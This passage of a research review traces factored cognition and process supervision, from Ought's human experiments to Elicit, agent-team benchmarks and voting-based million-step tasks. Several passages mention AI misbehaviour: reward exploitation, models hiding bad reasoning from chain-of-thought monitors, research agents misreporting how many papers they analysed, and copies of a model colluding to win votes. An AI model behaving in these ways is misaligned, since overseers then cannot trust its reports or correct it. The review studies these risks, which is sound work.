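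The first results were better than Wentworth's examples would suggest. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people consult an unreliable chatbot while answering difficult exam questions and questions about texts too long to read in the time allowed. The participants did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without help, but not as well as experts. They talked to the chatbot in ordinary conversation, with no special method for splitting up the questions.

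The 2024 programming study by Wen and colleagues is a closer test of Wentworth's prediction, because it did split up the material. Non-experts who worked with GPT-4's decompositions repaired two more of the 30 programs than experts did without them, which is a narrow success by Cotra's standard.

The result is less impressive by Wentworth's standard. His expert business owner has both kinds of knowledge, and the nearest equivalent in the study is an expert who also has the decompositions. Those experts did far better than either group. So the decompositions made up for missing expertise only when the experts had to work without them.

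Newer results have been weaker on harder material. In the 2026 debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges fell far short of the reliability a supervisor would need, even in the best arrangement.

The test may also get harder to interpret as models improve. Another commenter on Wentworth's post described a pattern in games such as chess, where machines are at first worse than people, then a person and a machine together beat either alone, and finally the person only makes the machine play worse. If a model is already better than the experts, a non-expert can match them by accepting everything it suggests. To learn about supervision, the experimenter would then have to include cases where the model is wrong or trying to mislead, and count how often the non-expert notices.

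## What the researchers did after 2020

Wentworth judged factored cognition as an outsider. The researchers who ran the experiments knew more about them than they published, so what they did next may be some evidence of what they had concluded.

Ought's turn to language models is weak evidence that it had lost faith in factored cognition, because people change projects for many reasons. Suppose an observer thinks there was an 80% chance that Ought would make this turn if it had lost faith, and a 60% chance if it hadn't, since the models were improving anyway. The observer would then multiply the odds that Ought had lost faith by only 1.33. Those numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make the turn strong evidence. The reasons people gave are more informative, although founders who need donors and customers have an incentive to describe a change of direction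 as continuity.

### From album reviews to forecasts

In October 2020, Ought wrote that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and gave no reason. Its film-review report had recommended larger trees and better instructions in January 2020, after the experiments that could have tried them had ended, though Ought may still have planned to resume them.

Ought's new project was Elicit, which began as a tool for judgmental forecasting. This kind of forecasting relies on people's judgment where there is too little data for a statistical model. One forecaster wanted to know whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade* if President Trump nominated a new justice. He split this into smaller questions and gave each a probability based on what he believed about Trump and the court. Ought wanted Elicit to learn from steps like these until it could suggest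 the whole breakdown. Users could then check individual parts even if they couldn't check the entire forecast.

Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gives several reasons for choosing forecasting. Good forecasts are useful to almost everyone, and human work is too expensive to supply them on a large scale. A model that imitates people probably won't become much better than they are. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, needs quick feedback, which long-range forecasts can't provide. Ought expected to also need factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, and called all three "yet unproven". Nine months after the film-review report, it still considered the question open and hoped forecasting would be a "proving ground".

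Ought later explained that many forecasts were limited by the research behind them, which better forecasting software would not fix. Elicit became a research assistant that finds scientific papers, extracts information from them and summarises the results.

Stuhlmüller and his co-founder Jungwon Byun gave a fuller account in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast. Stuhlmüller said the approach was in many ways still the same, and that if the models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments with them instead of people. Byun said they were both product people at heart, and that she wanted a more direct effect than researchers have when they publish a result and must wait for someone else to build it into a product.

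By this account, Ought had used people as stand-ins for models that did not exist yet. This is a better explanation of why Ought didn't resume the human experiments than of why it stopped them, because GPT-3, the first language model that could plausibly do this work, came out in mid-2020, about half a year after the experiments ended.

Nobody at Ought said the organization changed direction because the experiments failed. That explanation comes from Wentworth, who complained in 2022 that Ought was still trying to make factoring work with better interfaces and some machine learning when it should have admitted defeat. He was right that Ought had not given up, so its change of direction is poor evidence that people there had come to share his view.

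Donors evidently did not see the mixed results as a reason to stop funding Ought either. Between the film-review report and the forecasting post, Ought's *Updates* list an announcement of $3.8 million in donations, about seven times the grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended at the start. But the donors may have been backing the team or its plans for language models.

### Wei Dai's question

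Around 2023, Wei Dai, who also questioned Wentworth's comparison with companies, commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). He asked what had become of Ought's further experiments, whether this was its final update, and what the story implied about the "viability of factored-cognition style alignment schemes". Two years later, nobody had replied there.

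Other sources partly show what the researchers did next. In August 2022, a reader asked Ought whether anyone was still researching factored cognition. Ought was not sure whether anyone outside Elicit was, but named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested. The 2024 interview gives the founders' account of what happened to the experiments.

Ought had wanted a success that would help build a case for safety, so it would have had a strong reason to continue if it had thought a few more months with human workers would produce one. Its decision to stop suggests that it expected a convincing result to take more effort than it was worth. This is slight evidence against the bet, mainly against the hope that ordinary people would soon learn to find good decompositions. It is much weaker evidence about whether good decompositions exist.

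### Process supervision

In 2022 Ought made a general argument for its new direction in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust the whole system until its final results score well. At the other, they build it out of steps that people can understand, and train or check each step on its own merits. Astronomers similarly trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

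Suppose someone wants to know whether a drug trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who got the real drug. One subquestion might be whether the trial used a placebo. At the bottom of Ought's version of this tree, a small model reads one paragraph and answers the question "Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?" It gives a confidence level and points to the relevant phrases, so a person can check the answer in seconds.

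Ought's central condition was that nobody should train the parts jointly on the final result. Suppose a developer adjusted all the parts together until the system gave the correct verdicts on 1,000 papers. The part that looks for placebos might learn to answer "yes" whenever a large drug company paid for the trial, because those trials are usually double-blind. The verdicts would improve, but that part would no longer be checking for placebos, and its answer would mislead anyone who relied on it.

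Ought preferred process for two reasons. Some tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects over several decades, have no outcome to train on, or none that arrives in time. When there is a measure of success, corrupting it may be easier for a capable system than doing the task. A system whose steps each do a known job has fewer opportunities to do this, especially if each step uses a small model that can't contain much hidden knowledge.

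Ought acknowledged that competitiveness was the weak point. It wrote that end-to-end training, which adjusts all the parts of a system together, could almost always improve performance on any single measure. Vision and language programs originally had structured parts, but end-to-end systems had replaced them. Ought thought that reducing such training would help, though it did not expect to avoid it entirely.

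Ought also hoped that advanced process-based systems would protect themselves, with one part rejecting another's proposed change if it improved the results but blurred the roles of the other parts. A commenter did not see why anyone running such a system would include that rule, since they would be under strong pressure to train for the final result. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to survive where they saved money, such as when a company could use one general vision network in many kinds of robot arm instead of training a complete system for each. Another commenter replied that owners would also worry about outcome-trained systems misbehaving in unfamiliar conditions. In the discussion on another copy of Ought's post, someone objected that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it on specifying the outcome.

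By this point the bet had changed. In 2018 Ought was trying to find out whether people could split up complex thinking in general. For a product, the designers can choose tasks that split well. An experienced reviewer already knows the steps for judging a clinical trial, so nobody has to discover the decomposition, the step that had gone wrong in the album game. Elicit could therefore succeed even if the factored cognition hypothesis were false.

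Ought still described reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones as the fundamental problem, and it still wanted systems to do the splitting themselves eventually. But it could now offer something useful before solving that problem. It hoped that Elicit would prove there was a better way to do some complex tasks, and that other developers would copy it out of self-interest rather than concern for safety.

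### A programming library and a company

In September 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a library for writing programs that chain language model calls and inspecting each call. It came with a tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*. At an online meeting that month, Ought demonstrated programs that answered questions in different ways. One of them split the question of whether a trial had used a placebo into smaller questions.

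Ought wanted other alignment teams to share the remaining work. Its proposals included comparing how process-based and end-to-end systems improve with scale, and testing whether process-based systems hold up against an adversary. This work would have addressed the bet's claims about competitiveness and supervision much more directly than a successful product could.

Byun, one of the people most committed to making a model's steps visible, later concluded from ICE that visibility was not enough, which complicates the case for process supervision. In June 2026, on the *Radically Better Reasoning* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said that going through a model's steps in order was often a poor way to find a mistake, because the checker has to repeat most of the work, which becomes impractical as the record grows. She preferred separate tests, such as looking for contradictions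 or changing an input to see how much the conclusion changes.

Elicit separated from Ought in September 2023 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Ought (2023), an independent board of Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt had decided to sell the intellectual property to Elicit. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which raised $9 million. Ought kept a financial stake and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits.

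The board said the sale would let Elicit raise money and grow, and that it was financially prudent for Ought. By then Elicit had more than 200,000 users a month. They wanted help with scientific papers, and their number is evidence that a tool built this way can be useful, but it is almost no evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to split.

### Christiano and the other branches

As Wentworth recalls, Christiano's fallback plan was to return to more foundational research, and by 2022 Christiano had basically done so. This makes it sound as though the experiments changed his mind.

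Christiano gave a different reason for his theoretical work. He wanted to prevent a model from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. Most possible methods depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how that changes as they grow. He felt it should be possible to find a method that works however those facts turn out, so he tried to solve the problem in the worst case. That would have been a reason to do theory even if Ought's trees had worked well, because a tree that usually gives good answers would not meet a worst-case standard.

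He also kept his ties with the earlier programme. Ought gave him and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind most of the credit for any new ideas in its 2022 argument for process supervision, and he was on the board that sold Elicit a year later. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later advised the US government on evaluating advanced models. In September 2026 he joined the boards of OpenAI and its non-profit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). These jobs are weak evidence of what he thinks about decomposition.

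Other researchers continued separate parts of the programme. Irving and others kept working on debate. In 2022, William Saunders, who had suggested strategies for Ought's album game, and several colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. This method helps a judge without building a decomposition tree, and people found more flaws in the summaries when they had the critiques.

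In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested process supervision on mathematics problems. They trained one reward model, a model that scores another model's work, on people's judgments of each step in a solution, and another only on whether the final answer was correct. When they used each reward model to pick the best of many solutions, the one trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other. This is good evidence that labels for steps can help, at least in a subject where people can usually tell whether a step is right. But the reward model saw each step together with the problem and all the earlier steps, so the experiment did not test isolated workers.

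### When developers trained on outcomes

Developers trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, largely by rewarding correct final answers. The models were therefore not a victory for process supervision, even though their steps are in plain language. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried rewarding individual steps while developing its R1 model. It found that steps were hard to define and judge, that the model could exploit the rewards, and that the benefit did not justify the extra computation. This was close to what Ought had feared in 2022.

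On The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller joked that he and his colleagues had been "young and naive" when they committed to process supervision, but he thought their reasons had held up. Two days before the interview, Elicit had asked several research agents, including Claude, ChatGPT and its own, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had analysed. By his account, the typical reply was an apology and an admission that the agent had not analysed all 100. He blamed training that rewards reports for looking right. The test was informal, Elicit has a competing product, and he gave no results for individual systems, but the test illustrates a failure that someone who reads only the report would miss.

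Elicit wrote its own small programming language to guarantee that each step of a task happens. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, writes a short program with instructions such as "screen all these papers" and "extract the data from each". Ordinary software then runs the program, so the 9,999th paper goes through the same process as the fifth. The model that carries out a step can still get it wrong.

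Elicit's approach is also a weaker form of process supervision than Ought had proposed. Ought had wanted to build large systems from small models that people had trained and checked for particular jobs. Elicit still does some fine-tuning, mostly for efficiency, but relies on powerful models that other companies have trained on outcomes. Its structure controls how those models are used but has little influence on what they learned in training. This change weakens the argument about safety much more than the argument about useful products.

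Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, raised another problem, which is that many plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on reading models' chains of thought. If developers reward thoughts that look good, a model may learn to keep its bad behaviour out of them, leaving readers without warning. Developers who want to monitor a model's reasoning therefore have a reason not to train on it, which is nearly the reverse of what Ought recommended. Stuhlmüller suspected that the big laboratories often scored final reports against lists of criteria but put little work into evaluating the process, though he stressed that he was speculating.

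He responded to Labenz by separating what a model writes about its thinking from what it does. If a model draws a conclusion that depends on a paper's methods, but the record of its actions shows that it never opened the methods section, a checker can tell that something is wrong without trusting the model's chain of thought. He expected such records to matter most for questions such as whether any published paper refutes a claim. A model that finds such a paper can show it to the user, but if it finds none, it can only show that its search would probably have found one if it existed.

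Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from its April investor update, describes the company's technical aim as turning hard-to-verify tasks into easy-to-verify ones. Task decomposition and process supervision are now part of a longer list of techniques that includes consistency checks and tracing claims to their sources. Elicit's best market so far has been health economics, where drug companies estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost.

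Stuhlmüller thought it fairly tractable to check a trained model for important faults, such as contradictory claims, because a check can be useful without being complete. A reward signal for training has to be much more robust, because training will push the model to exploit any weaknesses in the signal. He thought it would be much harder, though not necessarily impossible, to break something like a company's strategy down entirely into parts that a computer could formally verify. He said it was still an open question whether it is better to check a model's process or its output.

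## Controlled experiments with trees of language models

Replacing human workers with models should have removed some explanations for the poor results of 2018 to 2020, because model labour is cheap, every copy of a model can follow the same protocol, and an experimenter can run the same tree a hundred times. But the first models did the work poorly, and most later experiments supplied a decomposition that a person had already found.

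### Early model trees, 2019 to 2023

Ought's 2019 trials with GPT-2 used the question set Complex Web Questions. One question asks which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. Ought's system split each question into subquestions, sent those to Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought gave no score for searching for each question whole, so the figure doesn't show whether splitting helped.

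Another trial tested whether GPT-2 could learn to split questions the way people do. For example, to estimate the number of cells in a certain species of frog, a person might divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. In 2019, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would work too. Ought also found that the model could learn the human steps only in a very rigid format. Ought considered both results weak evidence that training models to decompose questions might be promising. They concern the part of the ability claim about finding decompositions.

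OpenAI tried a much larger task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Jeff Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People who had not read the book could judge a step quickly, because they only had to compare a short summary with the text it was based on. For about 5% of the books, the final summary was as good as one written by a person.

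This supports a mild form of the supervision claim. Feedback on small steps taught a model to do a task whose final result takes a long time to check, although nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive the judges. The researchers had also fixed the decomposition in advance. One weakness of that decomposition is that a worker summarising chapter 3 can't know that a letter mentioned there in passing will decide the plot in chapter 30.

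Ought's study, *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert and colleagues, 2023), tested the competitiveness claim on questions about scientific papers. A person read the record of a program's model calls, found a step that had failed, and improved it or split it further. Accuracy was higher than with less decomposed programs, rising from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a trial, from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about papers on language processing.

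Those are large gains, but people found the decompositions. The improvements also included giving a step more context or asking the model to write out its reasoning, so splitting up the task may account for only part of the gain.

### Splitting the task or writing a better prompt

Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about this distinction in 2023. Christiano had written that agents built from language models consist of parts that solve tasks people can understand, and that progress with such agents seemed good for safety. Habryka doubted that this described even the systems of the time. He wrote that Auto-GPT, a program in which a model set itself subtasks and worked through them, did not work.

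Habryka wanted to distinguish factored cognition from prompting a model to think more productively. He had been looking for a while, but knew of no "not-extremely-gerry-mandered task" where handing off subproblems did better than a good prompt. He expected developers to rely more on end-to-end reinforcement learning, which he thought would make a big difference.

Christiano replied that models already gained a lot from imitating human steps, through chains of thought, simple decompositions and tool use. He conceded that more complex agents added only a little. He gave a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context, where each worker sees only part of the problem, would obviously improve performance about as much as chains of thought do. He also guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference.

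Another commenter offered the example of Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well by writing code. Its designers removed parts of the surrounding program one at a time and found that these parts mattered. Habryka agreed that this was a good example, but suspected that people built such systems partly because they couldn't train the models themselves. A laboratory that wanted the same result would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and a much simpler program around the model.

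Habryka was right about training, since developers went on to train reasoning models largely on outcomes. Christiano also predicted that models trained this way would still reason in steps that look understandable, break tasks into understandable pieces and use human tools. That prediction has held up better than his guess about end-to-end optimisation. But neither prediction settles whether hiding context from workers helps. Finding out requires comparing systems that hide context with systems that don't, on the same tasks and with the same resources.

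### One agent against a team with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both as a single agent and in four kinds of team. Every single agent and team had the same instructions, tools and total budget. This makes the comparison a test of competitiveness, because a team could not win just by doing more work.

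In the team design closest to a decomposition tree, an orchestrator agent hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them. The subagents don't talk to each other. In the other designs, agents discuss the task among themselves, with or without an orchestrator, or work alone and have their outputs joined without checking. The table gives average success rates.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Best of the four teams |
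|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Junior analyst's work | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

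The simple average over the six benchmarks is 45.5% for the single agent and 44.0% for the orchestrator's team. Without the financial tasks, the single agent's average rises to 47.6% and the team's falls to 40.1%. Differences of a point or two mean little, especially on the software and command-line benchmarks, where each model attempted only 20 tasks.

Individual runs show why the finance and Minecraft results differed so much. In one financial task, one subagent read the regulatory news, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, while a single agent had time only for a shallow look at each. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in the grid and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the crafting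 needed doing, because looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

PlanCraft therefore does little to refute the ability claim, because a worker in Ought's trees could answer a question without splitting it, and a good orchestrator would have left the wall to one agent. The result does show that these models, when placed in a team, split up tasks they should have left whole.

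The budget averaged about 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, so a team of three would have had about 1,600 each, including all their messages. Factored cognition's supporters hoped to use far more labour than one worker could supply, but this experiment ruled that out by design.

Finance Agent looks like the natural example Habryka was looking for. But the single agent's prompt may not have been the best possible, since Kim and colleagues kept the prompts identical and did not tune them for each model.

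They also found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If this holds, teams should become less useful for any fixed task as models improve. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. They call the 45% threshold their most robust finding, but they describe the term for it in their statistical model as unconfirmed after accounting for having only six benchmarks. The threshold also depends on an estimated effect of team size that could be either positive or negative. Their table has exceptions to the pattern, such as Workbench, where the best team beat a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

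Ought's film-review judges often overlooked missing evidence, and one result from the agent experiments bears on this problem. Single agents failed to use something established earlier in 16 to 25% of cases, compared with 24% for agents whose outputs were simply joined together and 8% for agents with an orchestrator. So a coordinator that sees all the reports can apparently catch many omissions. But no agent in the experiment tried to hide anything, so the result provides little evidence about the supervision claim.

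Larger teams spent much more effort on coordination. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with seven for one. At the small team sizes in this study, a tree did not reduce the number of turns. The orchestrator's team took about 28, and the agents who talked among themselves took 26. A tree ought to have an advantage because it has fewer connections, with nine for ten agents compared with 45 when all ten talk to one another.

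*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) found a similar pattern in web development. The tokens used per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. Beyond that point, total cost grew faster than team size. These figures measure the teams' spending, not their performance, so they concern only the cost side of the competitiveness claim.

### A million steps without an error

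Deep trees had looked hopeless under Ought's rule that every step must pass, because errors add up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting can overcome this problem under the right conditions.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

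Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy, and had to return one move and the new position. The next call started from that position. This setup is closer to Relay than to a tree, but its handover is ideal because three short lists of numbers fully describe the state of the puzzle. Relay's players, by contrast, inherited up to ten pages of notes.

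For each move, the system kept asking new copies of the model until one answer had k more votes than any other. If a vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, then

P(the right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Solving the whole puzzle requires the right answer to win the vote 1,048,575 times in a row. If p, the chance that a single vote is right, is 99.9%, which is about how reliable the model was, then one vote per move gives practically no chance of a perfect run. Requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. A lead of three takes only slightly more than three votes per move on average, or about 3.2 million in all. A lead of four would be enough for a task with a billion steps.

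This arithmetic works only if the steps are small. A worker who had to make 10,000 moves would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts, so collecting enough correct votes would take an enormous number of attempts. With one move per worker, the total number of attempts grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because they often signaled confusion. The error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten once a response exceeded about 700 tokens. Discarding these answers helped mainly by making two copies less likely to go wrong on the same move.

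With a required lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly. The hardest, move 10,241, took 18 votes. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. Both answers moved the same wrong disk but recorded its new position differently, so the system counted their votes separately. The error would have been harder to outvote if those votes had gone to a single answer.

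Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one, and Ought's film-review judges did not meet this condition. Under Ought's looser rule, a group of judges accepted a sound step about 85% of the time and a faulty one about 61% of the time. If each group cast one vote and the system required a three-vote lead, it would accept about 99% of sound steps but also about 79% of faulty ones.

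The result is impressive evidence for the competitiveness claim, because a cheap model reliably did what a stronger one could not do in a single long attempt. It provides much less evidence about the ability claim. The worker's strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. This strategy already solves the puzzle, and a short computer program could carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues state that they separated execution from insight and tested execution. When no strategy was supplied, models suggested this one most often, so they had already learned it.

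They suggest that the method could make AI safer, since workers with a narrow view are easier to audit and have fewer opportunities to collude. The experiment did not test this. Its voting protects against independent errors, but copies of a model with the same hidden aim could all give the same wrong answer and win the vote. An expert trying to mislead a judge, as in Ought's game, would look for this kind of shared error.

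### When the model has to find the decomposition

Meyerson and colleagues also report a small experiment in which they didn't give the agents a strategy. The agents had to multiply two five- or six-digit numbers, which is surprisingly hard for language models. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers. Others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones, more than a single agent did.

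This comes closer to testing the ability claim, because models found the decompositions and other models chose among them. But schoolchildren learn how to split up multiplication, and textbooks are full of worked examples. To multiply 48,213 by 7,306, a worker can multiply 48,213 by 7,000 and by 306, then add the results. Nobody has a comparable method for judging a novel's theme or designing a laser.

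*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) tested a system called DOLORES on more varied tasks. DOLORES divided the work among separate threads of reasoning, each covering one part. It usually beat other kinds of agent, and on two benchmarks DOLORES with an 8-billion-parameter model did better than the best competing agent with a 32-billion-parameter model.

The researchers checked whether DOLORES scored higher only because it used more tokens. They ran the strongest competing agent several times on each question, until it had used about as many tokens as DOLORES, and took a majority vote over its answers. Voting changed the competitor's scores by at most 0.024, and DOLORES still did better on all four benchmarks. Repeated voting may not be the best use of extra tokens, but the result is good evidence for the competitiveness claim on these tasks.

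However, DOLORES's instructions included examples of good decompositions. Without them, its scores fell by 70% on average. The researchers conclude that the models seem to decompose questions by matching patterns. That would be enough for a company with a thousand similar questions, since somebody could write a few good examples. But it is a problem for the factored cognition hypothesis, which is meant to cover tasks that nobody knows how to split. Ought's album-review game had also stalled at splitting the task.

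Kim and colleagues found one sign that splitting up a task isn't always the hard part. When they mixed strong and weak models in the same team on their web-browsing benchmark, teams with strong subagents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored 42%, compared with 32% when every member was strong. This makes sense if the subtasks in web browsing are fairly obvious, but it might not hold for a task like Wentworth's, where a single missed connection can spoil the plan.

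### Whether reasoning can be amplified without limit

After developers turned to reinforcement learning, Wei Dai asked what this implied for iterated amplification. His impression was that even after training on nearly everything people have written, models could not reason well enough for amplification to raise their abilities to any desired level. He thought this was why companies were mainly using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for correctly answering problems whose answers a program can check. Dai asked whether he was mistaken and, if not, where the limit was.

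He suggested that the limit might come from the models' design or training, from human reasoning, or from reasoning itself. If it comes from human reasoning, even HCH, the ideal tree of people, would never have worked. If it comes from reasoning itself, no reasoner could reach arbitrary levels of ability just by repeating the process.

One person replied that the truth was some mixture. Developers can fix faults in models, but HCH has a different limit, because reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. Observing something also often takes much less effort than working it out. Even a perfect reasoner can't predict a chaotic system such as the weather for long, because small measurement errors keep growing.

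This reply fits Christiano's guess that a ten-level tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. Such a tree might derive the mathematics, but it couldn't learn by reasoning alone whether starlight really bends near the sun. This limit applies to trees that only read and write text, and it was also Wentworth's reason for wanting real experiments. It disappears if workers can run experiments or look things up, as most agents now can.

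The same commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning partly does what amplification was supposed to do. A model takes a long time to solve a problem, and training then teaches it to solve similar ones faster. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way. According to a further reply, this works only if the model starts with reasonable guesses about which paths to explore, which it can learn from the many checkable examples in mathematics and programming.

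Another commenter thought the problem was communication. A person who thinks about a question for longer keeps the intuitions they build along the way, while a worker in HCH can pass only text to the next. The reader who doubted that anyone could become fluent in calculus in a day had made nearly the same objection.

Dai's question rests on a weak inference, because the companies' choice is mainly evidence about competitiveness. When a program can check the answer, rewarding correct answers is simple and cheap, and a company would prefer it even if amplification also worked at three times the cost. The choice is weaker evidence about questions with no checkable answer, which were the reason Ought and Christiano wanted amplification. But developers now have much less reason to find out whether amplification works on those questions, since they can keep making models more capable without it.

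Someone could test the three explanations more directly. In another discussion, a commenter noted that training a model on conclusions it has reached by reasoning is a simple form of iterated amplification, and invited sceptics to use such systems to show that the gains stop. Mathematics would be a good place to try this, because a proof needs no new evidence from the outside world. If the gains soon stopped there too, missing evidence could not be the reason. If a better model then got further with the same procedure, the limit would have been the earlier model, not reasoning itself.

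## Agent teams in use, 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 forum discussion about how far language models would get, one participant predicted that agent scaffolds, programs that coordinate many calls to a model, would fail for the same reasons as Wentworth's bureaucracies. The participant thought scaffolds already weren't working, because they need "competent problem factorization", which can't be an afterthought.

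The prediction named no task or date, so it is hard to say what would refute it. Companies were already selling agent teams. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) listed Claude Research, Grok 4 Heavy and the subagents in the coding program Claude Code, but added that many such set-ups relied on fancy prompts. Even Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), written for customers who had already decided to use a team, advised them to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

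Another participant distinguished tasks by whether they are "tag-team-able", which is easier to check. Suppose Alice is partway through a long task when her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable generalist who has her notes and a few minutes of her time. The task is tag-team-able if Bob can carry on smoothly. The participant expected future models to manage such tasks, but to struggle more when the work depends on many interlocking, project-specific facts that nobody can look up. Someone replied that even when a task can in principle be handed over, Alice may not know which facts Bob will need.

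### Handing work to a successor

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and each new session starts with no memory of earlier ones. A coding agent on a long project is therefore in much the same position as a player in Relay. In November 2025 Anthropic described how its early attempts at such projects went wrong. An agent would try to build a whole application in one session, reach its text limit halfway through a feature, and leave the next agent to guess what had been done. Later in the project, an agent would look at the existing work and declare the job finished too early.

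Anthropic's remedy was to have the first agent write a long list of features, all marked as failing, and start a progress file. Each later agent reads that file and the history of changes, picks one feature, builds and tests it, saves the working code, and updates the file.

| | Relay, 2018 | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | A shared document of up to ten pages, which could take a whole turn to read | A progress file and an automatic record of every change |
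| Next step | Often unclear | An unfinished item on the list |
| Tests | A good habit that some players adopted | A required part of each session |
| Length of a turn | Ten minutes | Until the agent finishes an item or runs out of room |

The main change is that the instructions now demand from every worker the habits that had seemed to help in Relay.

Bugs were the hardest thing to hand over in Relay, and *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler* describes a way around this. The agents were building a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. It had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and there was no obvious way to divide the search for a fault in such a large job. So the agents compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with their own compiler and the rest with GCC, an established one. If the result failed, the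 fault probably involved the selected files, and different agents could search different selections. This worked because a correct compiler already existed, whereas the 41 Relay players who never found their bug had no correct program to compare theirs with.

Better handovers are only part of the explanation, because the workers improved too. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had bet from the start on agents that run for hours. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story and so not a neutral source, the models weren't good enough for this in the company's first year. The coding agents make it more plausible that poor tools held Relay back, but they can't show how far its volunteers would have got with a feature list and a progress file.

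### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof of the theorem in 1995.

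According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success in their first attempts but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded only after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that agents editing the same files get in each other's way because their changes depend on one another and because changing one lemma forces the computer to recheck everything that uses it.

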